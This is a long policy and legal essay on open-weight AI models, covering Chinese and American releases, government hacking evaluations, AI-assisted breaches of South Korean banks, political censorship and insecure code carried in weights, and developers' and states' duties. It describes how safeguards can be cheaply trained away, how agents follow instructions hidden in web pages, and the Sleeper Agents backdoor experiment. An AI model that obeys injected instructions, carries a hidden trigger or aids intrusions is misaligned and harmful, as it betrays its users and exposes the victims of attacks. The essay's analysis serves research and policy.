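American companies have delivered more in practice. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super both spread quickly and can replace a Chinese model in many experiments. They are less dependable as a long-term safeguard against Chinese releases stopping. Before GPT-OSS, OpenAI had gone six years without publishing the weights of a language model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. Nvidia has a steadier reason to continue, but some of its releases are compressed or adapted versions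 of Chinese models, and those would stop if the originals did.

In Europe, Mistral has published useful models for three years, and several governments have built on them. But CFG estimates that Mistral's models are six to 12 months behind the leading American and Chinese systems, and says they cost more to use. In 2025, new European national models increasingly came from projects that train from scratch, such as Spain's ALIA and the EU's OpenEuroLLM.

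Computing power limits what these projects can do. CFG estimates that the EU hosts 5–6% of the world's AI computing capacity and the United States about 75%. It proposes that public bodies, which spend around €2 trillion a year in the EU, buy more from European open-weight developers. But it opposes a general requirement to buy open models, because closed ones are still better for many jobs and a bad public service would discredit the policy. Training from scratch removes the dependence on foreign weights but not on American chips and software.

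### Freer than with a closed service

Defenders of open weights reply that relying on these releases still compares well with renting a closed model. In 2026 the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo written with the Carnegie Endowment, reports that people abroad worried less about the model's dangers than about Washington holding a "kill switch". No government can remotely shut off a copy of Qwen that a university in Nairobi runs on its own computers.

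CFG counters that a country that adopts Chinese weights uncritically "substitutes one dependency for another". This is true of future versions, but it understates how much the two dependencies differ in the meantime. A team may have to stop work the day it loses a closed service, but it can keep using a downloaded model and take a year to choose a successor. Switching often takes little work.

Luong's worry is harder to answer. If developers everywhere start from Chinese models, Chinese companies could shape the architecture and data formats of later systems, and those are harder to replace than a single model. PyTorch's history suggests this can happen, although PyTorch is American and many researchers seem content with the result.

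Researchers also have less of this freedom with larger models. Anyone with a good laptop can keep running a small Qwen model, but most researchers who want to use Kimi K3 have to rent it from a hosting company, which may need Moonshot's permission to offer it.

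## Risks that travel with published weights

Once a laboratory or a criminal has downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back. The best evidence of danger so far concerns hacking, where open-weight models in 2026 were within a few months of the best closed ones. Researchers have also found that political censorship and a tendency to write insecure code can be present in the weights themselves, and some of this carries over to models that other people build from them.

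### What developers give up

A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard that fails and withdraw the model altogether. It loses these options permanently once it publishes the weights, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explained in July 2026. (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models.)

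Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily. In a November 2026 report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's select committee on China put the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing. Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, suggest that GLM-5.2 resists manipulative prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models do. But CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards, so such results mostly apply to the versions that hosting companies offer.

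A model's size still limits misuse a little, because most criminals would have to rent a model as large as Kimi K3 from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers much as a closed developer does. But not every host will, and smaller models run on hardware that a criminal could buy.

### How far behind open models are at hacking

AISI measures how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing the release dates of models that score about the same. Its researchers gave each model 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

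A longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attacker starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The seven-month figure is less certain because AISI has only a few of these simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

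Two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were unusually large advances in April 2026. A model five months behind the leaders after that jump can be much weaker relative to them than one that was five months behind before it. AISI warned that its July result didn't show whether open models would match the jump.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

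The institutes also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so these figures compare the models' ability, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3's safeguards were on but didn't prevent it from attempting every attack.

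A program that succeeds once in ten attempts can keep trying. If each attempt really has a 10% chance of success, ten attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one. In a real company, failed attempts might alert someone. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it best represents a small organisation with poor security.

Only weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. CAISI assessed the model in September and called it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) cite that finding in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* and describe their own tests at Anthropic, where GLM-5.3's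 ability to build complete attacks was comparable to Mythos Preview's. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in those tests GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 56.

On this test, an open-weight model caught up with the April jump in less than five months. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger, but others who tested the model also found large improvements. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result it had seen from an open model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out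 complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). GLM-5.3 therefore seems closer to the leaders at building single exploits than at carrying out long attacks.

### The South Korean breaches

On 30 September 2026, news emerged that intruders had stolen customer data from South Korean banks. Two weeks later, regulators counted 16 affected financial firms and about 100,000 exposed records, which included names, contact details and national identity numbers. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reports that regulators had found no evidence that the intruders took account or card numbers. Of the three largest banks involved, Shinhan had the most known victims, about 25,000 customers, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89.

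Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses in a network and work out how to exploit them. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) explains how ARTEX works. Security firms use such tools to test their clients' defences.

The most detailed evidence comes from the American security firm CrowdStrike, which published CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) on 7 October. Its researchers found files that the attacker had left in open folders online, including ARTEX settings and records of sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. For some of the Claude Code sessions, the attacker used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI. (Claude Code can work with other companies' models.)

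These files are good evidence of which tools one attacker used, and the targets in them overlap with the institutions that reported breaches. They don't show that the same attacker was behind all 16, and regulators were still investigating that in mid-October. President Lee Jae Myung was also cautious about the role of AI, saying that signs of AI agents had emerged in at least some of the attacks (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*).

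The attacker's identity is unconfirmed. Based on personal details in the AI records, CrowdStrike said the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong province (AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026)). Police were still trying to determine whether the attacker was one person or a group. The motive is also unclear. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that CrowdStrike described a possible financial motive, but Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) says the records contain no specific plan to make money.

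It's also uncertain whether downloaded weights played any part. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to AI models. If so, somebody else was running the model and could have cut the attacker off.

### Marginal risk

One way to judge what open weights contributed to an attack is to ask what the attacker could have done without them. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) define the marginal risk of a release as the harm it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If criminals would break into 100 companies a year without a model and 120 with it, the marginal risk is 20 break-ins a year.

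Their method has six steps. The table applies them to the South Korean breaches.

| Step | South Korean breaches |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Someone uses AI agents to steal customer records from financial firms |
| Estimate the risk without open models | Thefts already happened, including a massive one at Lotte Card in 2025, and attackers can also use closed models |
| Examine existing defences | Regulators found deficiencies at 130 of 555 firms, such as missing security updates and no round-the-clock monitoring |
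| Look for evidence of added risk | The main model was open-weight, but the attacker probably rented it and also used American products |
| Ask how easily people can defend against it | Firms can install updates, fix access controls and use AI to test their own systems |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody has shown how much work the AI did, or whether the attack would have failed without open models |

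On this evidence, publishing the weights may have added little to these breaches, and the model's price could have mattered more. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated that a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, although V4-Pro doesn't get as far. But DeepSeek could charge just as little for a closed model, so the low price is only partly a risk of open weights.

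Blanco reports a similar argument from Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert said that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and he considered this a reason not to ban open models. The next day, CrowdStrike named GLM-5.3 in an attack, though only in a supporting role. Lambert is right that there is much less evidence of actual harm than the test results might suggest. But the lack of known attacks is weak reassurance, because developers have no record of how their models are used on private computers. CrowdStrike learned which models this attacker used only because the attacker was careless.

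Marginal risk also depends on what a new model is compared with. GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out within about three months. A developer who compares each release only with the last open model can call every increase in risk small, even when the total is large. A fairer comparison would also include the models available on an earlier, fixed date.

### Political answers

A Chinese chatbot may refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre because the company filters its online service. A downloaded copy of the model doesn't have that filter, but if the developer trained the model to refuse, the censorship is in the weights and remains.

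Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36% of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models' answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. These models also censored more than the American models when asked in English, so the difference doesn't come only from what Chinese-language websites contain.

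This test couldn't have caught an American model avoiding sensitive American topics. In a broader test, reported in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. Models from all three places refused some questions or left out important facts, mostly in ways that suited the developer's home audience. So American models have political gaps too, but Chinese models are clearly worse on Chinese politics.

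CAISI's 2025 evaluation similarly found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. CAISI is an American agency and didn't run an equivalent test for American government narratives.

### Languages and insecure code

A model's weights also determine which languages it handles well. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models, including American and Chinese ones, on the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages. Accuracy was up to 24.3 percentage points lower in languages with little text online than in the best-supported ones.

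Developers also choose which languages their models support. Meta officially supported eight in Llama 3.1, none of them African, while Alibaba lists 119 languages and dialects for Qwen3, including Swahili. Listing a language doesn't guarantee good answers in it, but the longer list helps explain why projects outside Europe and North America have started to use Qwen.

Insecure code is a problem for models from every country. In *Purple Llama CyberSecEval*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023) at Meta tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. About 30% of the code the models suggested was insecure, and the more capable models were more likely to suggest insecure code. In 2025, the security company Veracode gave over 100 models 80 programming tasks and found security flaws in 45% of the results.

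CrowdStrike found that irrelevant details in a prompt can make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code (*CrowdStrike Researchers Identify Hidden Vulnerabilities in AI-Coded Software*, 2025). The company ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service couldn't affect the results. Researchers gave the model ordinary programming tasks and added irrelevant details about who the program was for. Without these details, 19% of R1's code had serious flaws. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. R1 also refused 45% of requests that mentioned Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

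CrowdStrike suggested that training on political rules may have had an unintended effect on the code; it didn't accuse DeepSeek of planting the flaws. Its explanation is plausible but unproven, since DeepSeek hasn't published the training data. The 19% and 27.2% can be compared with each other because they come from the same set of tasks, but not with Meta's 30% or Veracode's 45%, which come from tests that used different tasks.

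Another weakness arises when a model acts as an agent that reads web pages or emails, because an attacker can hide instructions in them that the agent may follow. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents built on a version of DeepSeek-R1 were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 may resist this kind of attack better than other Chinese models, which suggests that developers in any country can reduce the problem.

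### What derivatives keep

What a derivative keeps from the original model depends on how people make the derivative. The House committees' statement that a renamed derivative still carries "the original model's training and behavior" is therefore too simple.

Distillation can transfer political behaviour to a model from another country. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues found that DeepSeek's largest distilled model, which is based on Llama, reproduced memorised answers in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. They also tested Meta's original Llama model and a version of the distilled model that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship.

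Perplexity's retraining worked at the model's normal precision, but some of the censored answers came back when the researchers compressed the model. Compression is supposed to make a model smaller without changing what it does, and a large share of Qwen's derivatives on Hugging Face are compressed versions. A test of the original file therefore doesn't fully cover the version people run on their laptops.

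Deliberately hidden flaws could be harder to remove. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. The experiment shows that someone could hide a flaw in a model that further training might not remove, but it provides no evidence that Alibaba, Meta or any other developer has done so.

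Language gaps are easier to fix than hidden flaws. SEA-LION's developers, for example, continued training Qwen on text in Southeast Asian languages. They can check whether the training worked by asking the model questions in those languages, whereas someone looking for a hidden flaw may not know what to ask.

### What defenders and researchers gain

Open weights make many of these problems easier to find. CrowdStrike could separate R1's own behaviour from DeepSeek's online filters because it had the weights. AISI says some safety research requires access to weights, including some by its own Model Transparency team. When AISI and its partner institute assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, and K3's hosting setup allowed the institutes to run only a limited set of tests.

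Defenders can use the same hacking ability as attackers. By Z.ai's own count, GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some that were about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026). Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026).

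Open-weight models are especially useful to organisations that can't send their code or data to another company. South Korean banks must keep their internal networks separate from the internet, and after the breaches the authorities considered relaxing that rule so that banks could use AI in their defences. A bank with its own GPUs could run an open-weight model inside its internal network without any change to the rule. Banks have good reason to hurry, because demand deposits at the five largest fell by about 3% in the 11 days after the first breaches came to light (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*), though the breaches may not explain all of the fall.

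Closed models can also help defenders, and can reach them before attackers. Anthropic gave trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This head start is the strongest security argument for keeping the most capable models closed at first. If open models follow four to seven months later, software makers and their customers have that long to fix the flaws and install the updates. But nearly a quarter of the South Korean firms that regulators inspected had security deficiencies, and missing updates were among the most common.

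## Arguments that influence brings obligations

The South Korean thefts involved an attacker, banks with poor security, a company that probably resold access to AI models, and developers in China and the United States. The attacker committed a crime, but it is harder to say what the others owed the banks' customers, or what a developer owes a laboratory that has based years of work on that developer's models.

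One argument is that developers owe care before release because they can foresee harm. Another is that developers whose models become the default owe their users disclosure and notice. A third is that governments must stop people from using their territory to harm other countries. All three face serious objections, which usually leave a narrower duty than the one first proposed.

### Care before release

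The law of negligence provides the starting point. In the United States, a person who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty, failed to meet it and so caused an injury, as an article in the legal publication Lawfare explains. Another Lawfare article says that companies owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and that AI developers can breach it by releasing a model carelessly. For open weights, the argument runs as follows:

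1. A company owes reasonable care to people whom its activities foreseeably put at risk.
2. Publishing a model that is good at hacking foreseeably puts some people at risk.
3. Once others have downloaded the weights, the developer loses most of its control over how they use them.
4. The developer must therefore take most of its care before release.

The opening premise is ordinary law, but the inference that developers should take care before release because they lose control afterward is a reconstruction. The word "most" is there because a developer can still warn people after release and help software makers fix flaws.

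Publishing a model for free doesn't remove the duty. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares the opposite view to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused. The MIT License disclaims liability, but third parties, such as a bank customer in Seoul, never accepted its terms.

Reasonable care doesn't require every possible precaution. Under a classic American test from the judge Learned Hand, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Suppose a release would lead to 20 extra break-ins costing $500,000 each, or $10 million in total. Safety training that costs $2 million and prevents a tenth of them would save only $1 million, so the test wouldn't require it. A delay that costs $2 million but gives software makers time to prevent half of them would save $5 million,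 so the test would require it. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the example shows why reasonable care might mean delaying a release when users can easily remove a model's safeguards.

Delaying a model's release can also deprive researchers and defenders of its benefits. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter forms of liability partly because negligence takes more account of such benefits to others. According to a summary in The ALI Adviser, Ramakrishnan thinks only negligence law is broad enough to cover certain risks, including those from open-source releases.

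Developers can object that someone else chooses to do the harm, such as breaking into a bank. Lawyers call a later act that relieves the first person of liability a superseding cause. But *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a rule from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that a later act doesn't relieve the first person if it falls within the risk that person created. If a developer's own tests show that a model can write working attacks, a criminal using it to write one is the risk that called for care.

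The objection is still partly right. *Operational Agency* accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, though the developer may share liability if its system was too easy to exploit. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) takes a similar view of people who connect a model to social media to bully others. The developer's share of liability should also shrink as other people contribute more to the harm, for example by removing safeguards or training the model for attacks.

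Proving that the model made a difference, the legal counterpart of showing marginal risk, is probably a bigger obstacle. A victim would have to show that the injury wouldn't have happened without the developer's carelessness, and nobody has shown this for the South Korean breaches.

Ramakrishnan warns that liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, since the results could help someone sue them. A court can ask what a developer should have known, but that is hard to establish if nobody ran the tests. Ramakrishnan therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to check that developers investigate risks properly.

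This argument has the firmest legal support of the three. It implies that developers must test their models and take precautions in proportion to the danger, which is much less restrictive than a ban on open weights.

### What a default owes its users

Choosing a model family is a bet on what its developer will do next. The reliance argument says that a developer who knows that many people have made that bet owes them some information. This version is a reconstruction:

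1. If people depend on what you provide, you know it, and you can spare them a serious loss cheaply by telling them something, you should tell them.
2. Many laboratories and national AI projects depend on a few model families.
3. The developers know this, and some of them advertise it.
4. Disclosing important facts about a model and giving notice of changes usually cost little compared with the losses they prevent.
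5. Developers of default models therefore owe their users disclosure and notice.

Doubts about Qwen's mathematics scores led several teams to spend months trying to find out whether its training data contained test questions. Alibaba could have saved them this work by searching the data itself and publishing the result, without releasing the data. Advance notice of a change in release plans matters most to projects that take years. Chavez counted 14 national projects built on Llama. If Meta had warned a year ahead that its next flagship model would be closed, the projects' managers could have compared alternatives before they had to choose.

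One reply is that a gift creates no duty to go on giving. Someone who has let neighbours pick apples for ten years can still cut down the tree. This is a good answer to the claim that Meta or Alibaba must keep publishing models. It is a weaker answer to a request for notice before they stop, because they can give notice and still stop.

Foster describes "strategic market openness", in which companies give away parts of their AI systems for commercial advantage, so open models aren't pure gifts. If Alibaba benefits because researchers build on Qwen, it has some reason to consider how changes to its plans would affect them. This supports only a modest duty, because the researchers benefit too and chose Qwen freely. Choi's argument about charity concerns harm that a gift causes, so it doesn't settle what a company owes people who lose something when its gifts stop.

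American courts can sometimes enforce a promise that someone reasonably relied on, even if that person paid nothing for it. Without a promise, popularity alone is unlikely to create a legal duty. The duty is therefore mainly moral unless a developer makes a commitment, such as to announce licence changes six months ahead.

Expensive disclosure duties could also discourage companies from publishing weights at all. These duties should therefore grow with a developer's resources and the number of people who rely on its models. A student who uploads a popular derivative model might owe users an accurate description, while Alibaba could reasonably owe them answers about test contamination and a timetable for changes.

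### What states owe one another

In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Although nobody established who had laid the mines, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The court said that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used "for acts contrary to the rights of other States".

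*Cyber Due Diligence* (Coco and de Souza Dias, 2021) applies this principle to cyberattacks. A state's duty begins when it knows, or should have known, of a serious risk of an unlawful attack from its territory, even one that would cause no physical damage. The state must make a reasonable effort, known as due diligence, to prevent or stop the attack, and more capable states must do more. Because the state is responsible for its own failure to act, nobody has to prove that it ordered the attack.

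Extending the principle to open weights is a reconstruction:

1. A state must make a reasonable effort to stop people on its territory from violating other states' rights.
2. Some cyberattacks violate those rights.
3. A state may know, or be in a position to know, that a model about to be published on its territory would enable such attacks.
4. It should therefore take reasonable steps before the release.

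The principle fits attackers and hosting companies better than it fits the publication of weights. An attacker in Brazil who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on a local computer isn't using Chinese territory. If the attacker is in Guangdong, as CrowdStrike suspects in the South Korean case, China's duty concerns the attacker, no matter which country the model came from. If the attacker rents the model from a hosting company, the country where the company's servers are located may also have a duty.

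The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyberspace, also limits the duty to attacks that are under way or about to happen. Nobody can stop a model from spreading once people have downloaded it, so on this view a government would have almost no duty regarding releases. Coco and de Souza Dias disagree, arguing that states must also take preventive measures within their means, starting with adequate laws and institutions. Any duty to act before a release depends on this broader view being correct.

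States also disagree about whether the rule binds them in cyberspace. *Due diligence*, from the CCDCOE, the NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among the states that have treated due diligence as a voluntary norm, while Australia and a growing number of others consider it binding. Jensen and Watts note that some observers see the United States as reluctant to endorse or clarify the concept.

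Even if the rule is binding, it may not cover every theft of data. Coco and de Souza Dias note that some scholars think copying data doesn't always violate a state's rights. The theft of 100,000 customer records is therefore less clearly covered than an attack that shuts down the banks.

### The limit to physical consequences

Another possible basis is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. Under the articles, a state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm in other countries, or at least to minimize the risk. The articles cover unlikely disasters as well as probable smaller harms, and they require states to look for dangerous activities instead of waiting for evidence. Many people who worry about advanced AI want a rule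 like this for it.

But the articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a limit the Commission included to exclude the effects of economic policy and similar decisions. In the Commission's example, the articles cover the risk that a weapons stockpile will explode by accident, but they don't treat the later use of the weapons in war as a consequence of storing them. Almost all the harm that model weights might do similarly depends on somebody choosing to use them.

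An earlier draft, from June 2001, was even less favourable to the argument. In it, the International Law Commission (2001) wrote that the consequences must not flow "from an intervening policy decision". The final text omits those words but keeps the stockpile example, so the omission is little reason to think the articles cover published models.

Coco and de Souza Dias reply that the customary duty to prevent cross-border harm is broader than the articles and isn't limited to physical harm. They point out that the Commission defined harm to include damage to people, property and industry. That definition doesn't remove the physical requirement, which concerns how an activity causes harm rather than what kind of harm counts. Hacking a hospital could physically injure patients, but those injuries would not result from any physical property of the model. Their argument from older customary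 law is more plausible, though it remains disputed. The articles never became a treaty, according to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, a page last updated in 2015.

The dispute over the *Alabama* is a closer parallel to the release of a dangerous tool. British shipbuilders built the warship for the Confederacy during the American Civil War, and the Confederacy used it against Union merchant ships. In the arbitration that followed, Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The United States wanted a standard that rose with the danger and with the state's power. The International Law Commission reports that the tribunal leaned towards the American view and said that a neutral state must amend its laws when they are inadequate.

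A government today therefore couldn't excuse inaction just by saying that its laws allowed a release. The comparison has limits, because the case was about neutrality in wartime and was decided under rules that both governments had agreed for the arbitration. The ship was also built for one customer, while a published model is available to everyone, including people defending themselves against attack.

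In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states are obliged to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They base this obligation on the right to life and the precautionary principle, which calls for action against grave threats even when the science is uncertain. Their argument avoids the problem of physical consequences, but it applies equally to closed models and has much less bearing on ordinary crime.

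### Countries and closed models

China isn't a single agent, so the fact that Chinese models lead doesn't mean that China as a whole owes the world something. Alibaba decides what to publish about Qwen's training data, and a doctoral student in Shanghai has no more say in that than one in Nairobi. Duties of care and notice therefore belong to the companies that make these decisions. The government has separate duties because it can pass laws and police its territory, and it can fail in them even if it didn't control the company.

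State ownership, subsidies or direct orders would involve a government more closely in the decision and increase its share of responsibility. Foreign critics would need evidence of such involvement in each case.

Developers of open models can also object that the arguments single them out. Researchers still use OpenAI's closed GPT models more often than Alibaba's Qwen. The reliance argument therefore implies that OpenAI owes researchers at least as much notice as Alibaba does, and it may owe more because researchers can't keep a copy of a closed model.

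The argument from foreseeable harm treats open and closed developers differently. Both owe care, but a closed developer can provide some of it after release by watching for misuse. In *Geopolitical Considerations*, NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, reports that OpenAI told the US government it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using its models. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if it had published the weights. NTIA also concludes from the case that hostile states may use closed models even when open ones are available, so closed developers can't claim that keeping the weights private meets their whole duty.

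### Llama in Chinese military research

A case from 2024 tests these arguments because it involves an unwelcome use but no known injury. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024), a Reuters report, describes a paper by six Chinese researchers, some from institutions under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body. They trained Llama 2 13B on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence, and hoped to use it for strategic planning and command decisions too. It is unclear from the paper whether the army had put ChatBIT into service.

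Meta's licence prohibited military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised. It had few ways to enforce the ban because the weights were public. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) concludes that the technical availability of weights matters more than legal restrictions on their use.

ChatBIT's value is uncertain. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records used to train it "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. That comparison understates Meta's contribution, because ChatBIT needed only a small dataset after Llama had already learned from a vast one. Meta's other defence, that one outdated American model made little difference to China, is stronger, because the researchers could have started from one of the Qwen models of similar size that Alibaba had already published.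 NTIA says it is unknown how much American open models add to foreign military research.

Under the argument from foreseeable harm, military use of Llama was foreseeable to Meta, because its licence mentioned it. But a negligence claim also requires an injury, and no report identifies one. Refusal training would hardly have helped, since summarising intelligence looks much like summarising anything else. The only precaution sure to keep Llama from the Chinese army was to withhold the weights from everyone, which is hard to justify for a model that others could easily replace.

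The reliance argument doesn't apply. Meta owed these researchers nothing, because they had broken the terms on which it offered the model.

The due diligence argument also fails, because military research doesn't in itself violate other states' rights, and even some spying may not. The US government may have good national security reasons to keep useful technology from a rival's army, but those reasons don't show that Meta or the United States wronged anyone by allowing the release.

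### Swapping the countries

A fair principle should apply equally when the countries are reversed. Suppose a US military laboratory trained Qwen to sort intelligence reports. Alibaba would have even less reason to complain than Meta did, because the Apache licence on many Qwen models permits military use. The use would be just as foreseeable, and again there would be no known injury. Someone who condemns ChatBIT but accepts the American version is objecting, perhaps reasonably, to the Chinese army rather than to how Meta released Llama.

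In November 2024, the month of the Reuters report, Meta changed its rules to let US government agencies use its models, according to RSIS (2025), a Singaporean school of international studies. RSIS adds that the US Defense Department had explored similar military applications with American technology companies. After the change, Meta no longer treated military use as harmful in itself, and instead allowed or prohibited it depending on whose military it was.

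The argument from foreseeable harm easily passes the test for actual crimes. If the South Korean attacker had relied mainly on OpenAI's GPT-OSS instead of a DeepSeek model, the customers' losses would have been the same, and OpenAI would have owed the same care as DeepSeek.

The reliance argument also still holds. Meta owed notice to projects that depended on Llama, and Alibaba would owe it to projects that depend on Qwen. Each company's obligation grows with the number of people who would struggle to switch, so more of it shifts from Meta to Alibaba as Qwen replaces Llama.

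Due diligence is harder to apply evenly. A government that monitors its internet closely is better able to detect attacks, so the same rule may demand more of China than of a state with less control. That difference would be fair, because it depends on capacity and would apply to any government with similar powers. But it would be unfair for the United States to accuse China of breaching a duty that it doesn't accept for itself. The United States argued for the demanding standard in the *Alabama* case, but is now among the states that seem reluctant to endorse due diligence in cyberspace.

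### Who could owe what

Özcan and colleagues divide responsibility among three broad groups: those who build and fund AI, those who evaluate it and set standards, and those who govern and enforce. They place developers in the same group as the platforms that distribute models. The two are worth separating because a company that runs a model for customers can still act after the developer has lost control. The division below is a reconstruction.

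| Actor | Possible duties | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test for serious dangers before release, take proportionate precautions, answer important questions about training data, give notice of closures and licence changes | They know most about the model, and others rely on their plans |
| Model hosts | Act on clear evidence of abuse, label models accurately, announce removals | They can still cut off customers or take down files |
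| Releasing states | Maintain laws and agencies that can assess serious risks, act against attacks from their territory, warn other states | They control the territory and make the law |
| Adopters | Install security updates, test the version they use, keep copies and plan for a replacement | They know their own systems and choose what to depend on |
| Researchers | Name the exact model, test important findings on a second family, report dangerous flaws responsibly | Other researchers build on their results |

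Hosts differ in how much power they have. A company that runs DeepSeek's models can close a criminal's account, while a site that only distributes the files can delete its own copy but not the copies people have already downloaded. Hosts also have to weigh abuse against their users' privacy, so it is more reasonable to ask them to act on clear evidence than to read everyone's prompts.

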